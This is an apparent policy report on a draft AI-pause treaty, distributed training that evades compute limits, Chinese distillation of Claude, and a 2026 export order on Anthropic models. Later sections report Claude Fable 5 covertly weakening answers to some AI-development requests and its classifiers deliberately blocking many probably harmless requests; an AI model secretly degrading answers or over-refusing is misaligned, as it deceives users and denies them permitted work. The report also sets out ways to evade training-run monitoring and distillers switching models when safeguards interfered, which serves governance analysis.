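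The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and halt production at any factory it could not monitor. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. At the declared sites, companies could keep running existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was training a prohibited one. If the inspectors could not check this reliably, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

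The treaty's most unusual part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, produce better AI chips, or find ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Without this ban, the training limits would soon fail. The slowest published estimate is that the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. At tenfold a year, this would take two years.

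To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They point to American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen produces it. They also cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

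Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. People who reported violations would get asylum. Members could respond to a country that persisted, even one that had never signed, with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort airstrikes on data centres.

Under the inspection clause, the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of their own sites, because both sit on the Executive Council, which must approve every such inspection by consensus. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft expects to do much of the checking anyway.

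### What inspectors can check

Ansari's survey of hardware controls sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. Some appear at more than one level, because a simple version may work years before one that can withstand a hostile state.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, customs data |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, identity checks on cloud customers |
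| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments have signed it cryptographically |

Checks that don't rely on trusting the chips' owner would be the most useful to rival states, but they are among the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that a trustworthy version would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and colleagues hope that refitting existing chips could cut the second stage to one or two years, if governments already know where the chips are.

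A developer might also prove what it trained. It would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would pick one interval, repeat the training from the first saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next. Researchers still need to make this efficient and secure against developers determined to cheat.

Cruder methods work better when operators are not trying to evade them. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods acknowledges that it is hard to make indirect monitoring robust against deliberate evasion, and recommends research on secure chips instead.

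Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A state with a good laboratory can open a chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Scher and colleagues accept that until such hardware is widespread, a treaty would depend mostly on people visiting data centres.

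### How governments could lose the option

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign. Barnett, one of the draft's authors, therefore asks whether governments could still adopt such a plan if they changed their minds later. He describes 15 developments that might prevent it, in four groups:

- **Hardware.** Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production, or owners find ways to defeat the monitoring. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave few records.
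- **Training limits.** Better methods, entirely new kinds of AI, heavier use of inference or training spread over many sites let people build dangerous models without breaking a limit that inspectors can enforce. Restrictions on research might also fail.
- **Dangerous models.** Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help.
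- **Politics.** People come to depend on AI, AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, nobody is willing to punish violations, or relations between the great powers break down.

Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in methods, the arrival of new kinds of AI, and all three involving dangerous models. Nobody can undo a discovery or collect every copy of a file. He considers four others reversible, including companies' political influence and a refusal to accept inspections. He rates the remaining six, such as the loss of existing chips, as difficult to reverse.

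This is why he thinks prevention has to come before a dangerous model exists. Because nobody can verify that a model has been deleted, even an unreleased one would require lasting surveillance of its developer's computers. Other governments would also have to worry that somebody had already copied it.

He also defines a dangerous model broadly, to include any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful successor, or that someone could modify into one. Under that definition, governments would have to act well before anyone built a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

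The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Claude Mythos Preview came eight months later. If a model already in use were dangerous, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies for any of the 15 developments, and Barnett concludes that governments should act early. He recommends fairly cheap steps, such as requiring location checks that owners cannot turn off, steering small buyers towards renting chips, and keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries. That uncertainty also makes it hard to say how much these steps would help. But most of them would also help to enforce existing export controls, so they could be useful even to a government that doesn't share Barnett's fears.

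### Training over the internet

The 16-chip limit depends on small clusters being unable to combine to train a large model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines two ways they might do so. One developer can spread a run over several clusters, or a community can pool computers owned by many people.

The obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different data. After every step they exchange the corrections they have calculated, so that all the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre this is quick. A home internet connection can upload about 60 million bits a second. For DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits for each correction, one exchange would take

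2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The factor of 2 accounts for each computer both sending and receiving. Training V3 took about 235,000 such steps, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, that needs far fewer exchanges. It works like this:

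1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference combines the effect of all its steps.
4. The sites share these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the old weights, so all of them have the same new model, and the cycle begins again.

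In its simplest form, the update is

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

where α sets how far the model moves. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites change it to 0.46 and 0.44. The differences are 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.05. With α set to 1, the new weight is 0.45.

Exchanging updates once every 500 steps cuts communication 500-fold, and the resulting models were only slightly worse. Quality falls as the number of sites grows, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

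Developers can also shrink each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model called Covenant-72B over the internet, split most of the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Every number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so compared with sending everything at 32 bits they saved a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

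Each site kept most of what it had not sent and added it to the next round.

### How large the runs are

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with enough chips, normally eight or more Nvidia B200s |
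| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributing computers, mostly with consumer chips |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo in late 2024. The sites worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so communication took up about 16% of the time. Epoch AI found that the model performed about as well as one that Alibaba trained with a similar amount of compute around the same time, so spreading the work over the internet apparently did little to reduce performance.

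Covenant-72B was the largest such run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. They let strangers join and tested samples of the contributions to see whether they improved the model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. The result is respectable because Meta used almost twice as much text, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Big runs over the internet can also go badly. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

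DiLoCo requires every site to have enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis-8B, a smaller model, was trained without that requirement. *Agora*, a 2026 paper on the system behind Pluralis-8B, describes splitting the model among computers, with compressed signals passing between the parts. People with ordinary graphics cards could therefore take part, and *Agora* reports that training went almost as well as in a comparable centralised run.

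Training over the internet is far from the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But it found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

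Epoch AI doubts that the growth trends in internet training will last, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. It looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It concludes that training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but that internet training won't reach the frontier this decade.

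The largest runs since then fit the cautious view. Covenant-72B came about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier, although two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

But the treaty's limits are far below the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins, and all four runs in the table would have needed approval from inspectors. Further training of an existing model is even better suited to the internet. When developers teach a model to reason by trial and error, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each computer can do alone. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 scattered machines in this way.

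### Closing the gap

MIRI has tested its own plan against this threat. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a wealthy developer that keeps every site below the 16-chip limit and connects the sites over ordinary internet lines. He found that such a developer could exceed every threshold in existing or proposed rules. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for the treaty's threshold and almost $4 billion for California's.

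The most expensive runs would also waste computing power. A model trained this way with a nominal 10²⁶ FLOP would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates for larger runs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. He also assumed that the developer has an almost unlimited supply of good text. The estimates for runs at the treaty's limit are more reliable, since Covenant-72B was trained at close to that scale.

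MIRI responded by extending the draft to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, a change explained in its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could otherwise hold a large model while staying below the limit on computing power. According to MIRI, the new rule nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Pluralis has split a model among sites, and a developer could get round the memory limit in the same way, but would lose some efficiency.

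Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic or capping connection speeds would help much, because most traffic is encrypted and a site would need less capacity than an average American household has. Low-communication training could also undermine a method meant for declared sites, in which inspectors would allow only slow links between groups of chips so that the chips could run models but not train large ones. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses DiLoCo-style training as an example of how an operator might defeat this method.

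He has more confidence in chip registries, location checks, informers and ordinary detective work. Distributed training is inefficient, so a developer violating the treaty needs more chips than an honest one would, which gives governments more to find. Kryś, Sharma and Egan similarly think that export controls remain useful when training is distributed.

MIRI also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would reveal it. This is persuasive for a run near the frontier. But a run just above the treaty's limit would need only a handful of sites, by Rahman's estimates, and a small, loyal team might keep that secret.

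How much a small violation matters depends on whether the research ban works. With the methods of 2025, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than models anyone can already download. If methods kept improving in secret, a run of that size would produce a more dangerous model every year.

### Objections and replies

Many critics think such a treaty is unenforceable. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of research on catching hidden chips, suggests that every such policy may have a threshold below which training runs are too small for anyone to police. Ansari cites a more radical sceptic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as simply distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling computers in general.

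MIRI's researchers accept part of this. Barnett writes that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if methods improved until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. The disagreement is about whether governments can stop research into such methods. The failure to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s suggests that this would be hard. But new training methods need testing, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that many gains appear only in large runs, which the treaty would prohibit. A research ban might therefore slow progress a good deal even if some people ignored it.

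Others object that the treaty is too intrusive, because American and Chinese inspectors would see the code and data behind each other's larger training runs, and researchers would have to answer questions about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that governments have carried out comparable inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear missile sites, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. They would allow less intrusive inspections at military data centres. No army would accept the treaty without this kind of concession, but a military site is also where a government would most likely hide a forbidden project. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supplies and purchase records could partly make up for the lack of access.

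The plan would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide what everyone else may train, and the draft lets them consider off-switches built into the world's AI chips. Ansari expects countries that import their chips to resist this. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out that decentralised training might spread power more widely, but the treaty would restrict research into it.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but to other readers the treaty looks like a large and certain transfer of power meant to prevent one that may never happen.

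Finally, some states would refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so they consider a similar record unacceptable. They would reward members with access to chips and threaten other states with sanctions and, ultimately, force. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects would probably be willing to stop other countries' projects too. Even so, a threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe when the country that owns them has nuclear weapons.

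No government is ready for the full treaty, so its drafters propose building up to it, starting with openness about AI projects and measures to build trust. Some parts could come sooner. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 papers mentions more than 20 ways to check that countries are respecting limits on AI research, and calls legal protection for whistleblowers the easiest because it requires no new technology.

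## Distillation: copying Claude's abilities through its public interface

Limits on computing power work best when every developer must do the expensive part of training on its own. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer skip some of that work. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a very large scale.

### From answers to a new model

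Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. (Helen Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.) A large "teacher" model labelled examples, and a smaller "student" model learned from the probability the teacher gave to each possible label. If the teacher gives a photo a 90% chance of showing a husky, 9% a wolf and 1% a cat, the student also learns that huskies look more like wolves than like cats.

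Claude's customers see only its text, so distillation through a public interface takes a simpler form:

1. The developer writes or collects many prompts that exercise the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the programs the teacher wrote or checking its sums.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

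In the last step, training reduces

loss = −average of log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged. Once training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers also using a strong teacher model to remove errors from existing training data, or to grade the student's own attempts during trial-and-error training. Some of this grading requires a capable model, such as judging whether a large program still works after translation into another programming language.

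Distillation isn't improper in itself. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude covertly, against its terms of service. It also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

### Why copying is cheap, and what gets lost

Discovering a new ability is expensive because a company has to try many methods, most of which fail. Experiments take up most of the computing power AI companies buy, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company that distils somebody else's model avoids these experiments and pays only for the model's answers.

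Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic has long charged for the output of its mid-sized Sonnet models, that much text would cost $60,000. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on it once would take

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A single H100 could do that in about three weeks. DeepSeek used more than 4,000 times as much compute to train V3, the base model for R1.

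The student has to be a fairly good model already, so somebody must still pay for its first stage of training. It also helps if the student is large. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the smaller ones learned much less:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier contest problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
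| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Factual knowledge also transfers poorly. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tests that rely on recall. A student model may do well on problems like the ones it trained on but less well on others. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to practise by trial and error, which requires chips and a large supply of suitable exercises.

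A White House memo of April 2026 said that models made by covert distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation of distillation on 23 February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

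In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Three months later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the numbers were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
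| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies collected conversations through middlemen. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models so that it could collect customers' conversations with those models.

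Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. They showed the customers Claude's answers and saved those answers as training data. In one case DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers almost certainly did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

Anthropic detects these campaigns mainly by looking for patterns across many accounts. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from accounts that act together suggest a campaign, even if each request looks harmless on its own. To identify those responsible, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and technical details attached to the requests, and asked other companies what they had seen. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude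 model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies learned. Most of Z.ai's requests were for Claude to tidy up material that Z.ai had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary help building its training systems. Outsiders can't check the figures, and Anthropic competes with all these companies.

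The accused have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander". Fudan University's commentary *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a fuller version of the Chinese case, describing distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security. Its description of the technique is fair, but it doesn't answer the allegations about stolen credit cards and false identities.

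### Other accusations and the House report

Anthropic's American competitors have reported similar activity. Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI described the Chinese distillation business as a "maturing ecosystem". Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

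On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. The committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. They also held classified briefings, which the public cannot assess, and drew on an advisory that three American security agencies published in September.

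That advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement to it.

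The advisory's account of DeepSeek doesn't fully fit the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but most of the listed models came out later, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. DeepSeek may have used their answers to train later updates of V3 and R1, but it couldn't have used them to train the original models that drew so much attention.

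The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. At ordinary prices, though, that data would have added little to the total. The more important omission is what American companies spent building the models that produced the data.

### How much of the progress it explains

Toner accepts that Chinese companies distil American models and benefit from it, but doubts that distillation is the only reason they keep up, or even the main one. She points to inventive Chinese scientists and to other ways of obtaining secrets. In 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a research idea may fit into a single sentence.

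Epoch AI puts most weight on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai put together. Epoch considers three ways for companies with few chips to make up such a gap:

- **Inventing better methods.** DeepSeek has produced several that other companies admire. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies also pay the highest salaries.
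- **Copying methods.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But American companies read Chinese papers too, so both sides gain.
- **Using the stronger company's models.** This mainly helps the companies that are behind, so Epoch considers it the most convincing explanation of the three.

Epoch's evidence on distillation is patchy. Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved several times the compute of the first stage of training when measured on GPQA, but hundreds of times or more on MATH, which suggests that gains on a single test can be misleading. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat similar models across several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can produce several-fold compute savings across a broad range of abilities,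 but probably not tenfold.

Even a several-fold saving is worth a lot of time. Take the developer with one-seventh of its American rival's computing power, who would need about 21 months to catch up if better methods cut the compute requirement threefold a year. (The faster estimates of catch-up probably include some distillation already, so using them here would count it twice.) If distillation makes that developer's compute go s times as far, the wait becomes

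years = log(7 ÷ s) ÷ log 3

For s = 3 the wait is about nine months, and for s = 5 it's less than four months. On these assumptions, distillation would offset more than half of the disadvantage.

That makes the House committees' use of "much" plausible, especially for models from 2026. When Epoch wrote in April, the public knew of 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Anthropic has since reported more than ten times as many. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is harder to defend. Epoch found that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be strange if they were mostly copying.

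CNAS regards distillation as a serious threat. It argues that Chinese companies compete in a brutal market and would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it weren't profitable. But CNAS also explains why nobody can measure the effect properly. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the Chinese company has. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, perhaps because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese companies concentrate on what customers will pay for.

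Anthropic argues that if Chinese progress comes partly from Claude, it is weaker evidence that clever engineers can do without American chips. It also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Both points are reasonable, but they support export controls, which Anthropic already favoured, and distillation still reduces the number of chips a company needs for a given result.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

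The most direct defence is to hide the model's reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than the final answer alone. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. As a result, programmers trying to work out why Claude made a mistake have less information, as do outside researchers studying how it reaches decisions.

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new customers who connect their own software to Claude from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Some legitimate programs routinely make such changes, for instance to shorten a long conversation or to switch the available tools partway through. Anthropic tells developers on its support pages that these programs may need adjusting.

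Anthropic can check accounts by requiring suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on students, start-ups and security researchers, because fraudsters often posed as them. Honest people in these groups face longer delays and must provide more personal information. Toner warns that many measures against distillation will also flag legitimate customers.

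These checks have a gap when companies use Claude through a cloud provider. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. Weakening that promise would help Anthropic spot distillation but expose other customers' confidential information.

A more controversial defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get bad answers and have no way of knowing.

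Anthropic had already tried something close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It secretly weakened the model's answers to some requests for help with developing frontier AI. The company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to build, because users can probe visible ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). After developers protested, Anthropic apologised. It now openly sends such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026). Honest AI developers now know which model they are getting, but they still can't use Fable 5 for that work.

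Companies can also warn one another about distillers, who may spread their requests over several companies so that each sees only part of the campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing some information since at least April 2026, but Toner reports that their lawyers advise caution because competition law restricts cooperation between rivals. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what they may share. Sharing also carries a risk, because one company's mistaken suspicion could lead several others to refuse service to an honest customer.

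Finally, the government could punish the companies responsible. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and penalise foreign distillers. DW reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese models. Sanctions would also hurt American businesses that have built products on those models. Toner fears that an exclusive focus on distillation could draw staff away from more serious problems, such as detecting Chinese cyberattacks that use American AI.

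### Access as a form of release

All these defences can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company can't sell a model's answers without letting customers see them. Selling access therefore spreads part of a model's ability even if the company keeps the weights secret. Banning an account doesn't recover the answers it has already collected, and its owner can sell them on.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. The student model's developer decides what it should refuse, if anything. The original company can't keep the student from gaining dangerous abilities by blocking only dangerous questions. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation helped a student towards dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the collected conversations contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for nearly everything.

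GLM-5.3 may have acquired hacking skills from a closed American model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers prepared for GLM-5.3 by collecting solutions to hacking challenges from another American company's best model. They had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards against hacking interfered. If the solutions were used to train GLM-5.3, as the timing suggests, skills from a closed model are now in weights that anyone can download. Other developers can now distil GLM-5.3 without a false account.

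Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. Withholding a model from most customers seems to be the strongest defence, but it also restricts honest users the most.

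## The June 2026 export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A company that distils Claude gets only some of its abilities, but anyone who obtains the weights gets all of them and can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or permission. In January 2025 the United States issued its first export rule on model weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

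### Leaks and theft

The LLaMA leak of early 2023 probably took no hacking at all, since any of the researchers whom Meta had approved could pass the file on. The stakes were fairly low because LLaMA was a small model by today's standards. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about an eighteenth of the European threshold. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, itself.

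Developers of closed models don't release their weights, so a thief has to break in or recruit an employee. The size of the weights helps defenders because large files take longer to copy. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take a little over two hours to copy at 1 billion bits a second, but nine days at 10 million. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which is one of its more than 100 security controls. The limit gives staff longer to notice a theft, but it would not stop somebody who could switch it off or who carried the weights out on a drive.

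Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights by December 2025, but the 2023 break-in at OpenAI showed that outsiders can get into a leading AI company. Government hackers would have far more time and money.

Export law adds little protection against theft, because thieves are already breaking the law. It is more useful when a company wants to run its model in a foreign data centre, because the government can refuse a licence if security there is poor.

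### The first export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, better known for its chip quotas, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the American export control list as ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, identifies a type of product or technology so that exporters can check whether they need a licence.) At the time, no model was publicly known to have passed that threshold.

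There were three large exemptions:

- Weights that a developer had published.
- Closed models less capable than the best published model.
- Models that somebody had made by further training a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ FLOP or 10% of the original amount, whichever was larger.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, judged that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks". It also reasoned that someone planning harm has no reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. That is sensible, but it made the rule's coverage depend on what other people published. If DeepSeek released an open-weight model stronger than an American company's second-best closed model, the company could then export that closed model's weights without a licence.

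The third exemption was also generous. Someone who started from a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could add another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

BIS never enforced the entry. The Trump administration dropped it with the rest of the Framework in May 2025 and did not replace it. When officials became alarmed about an Anthropic model 13 months later, they had no working rule written specifically for model weights.

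### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions on hacking, went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was much wider than for any earlier model. Security professionals joked on launch day about how wide it was, according to an open letter quoted in Defense One (2026).

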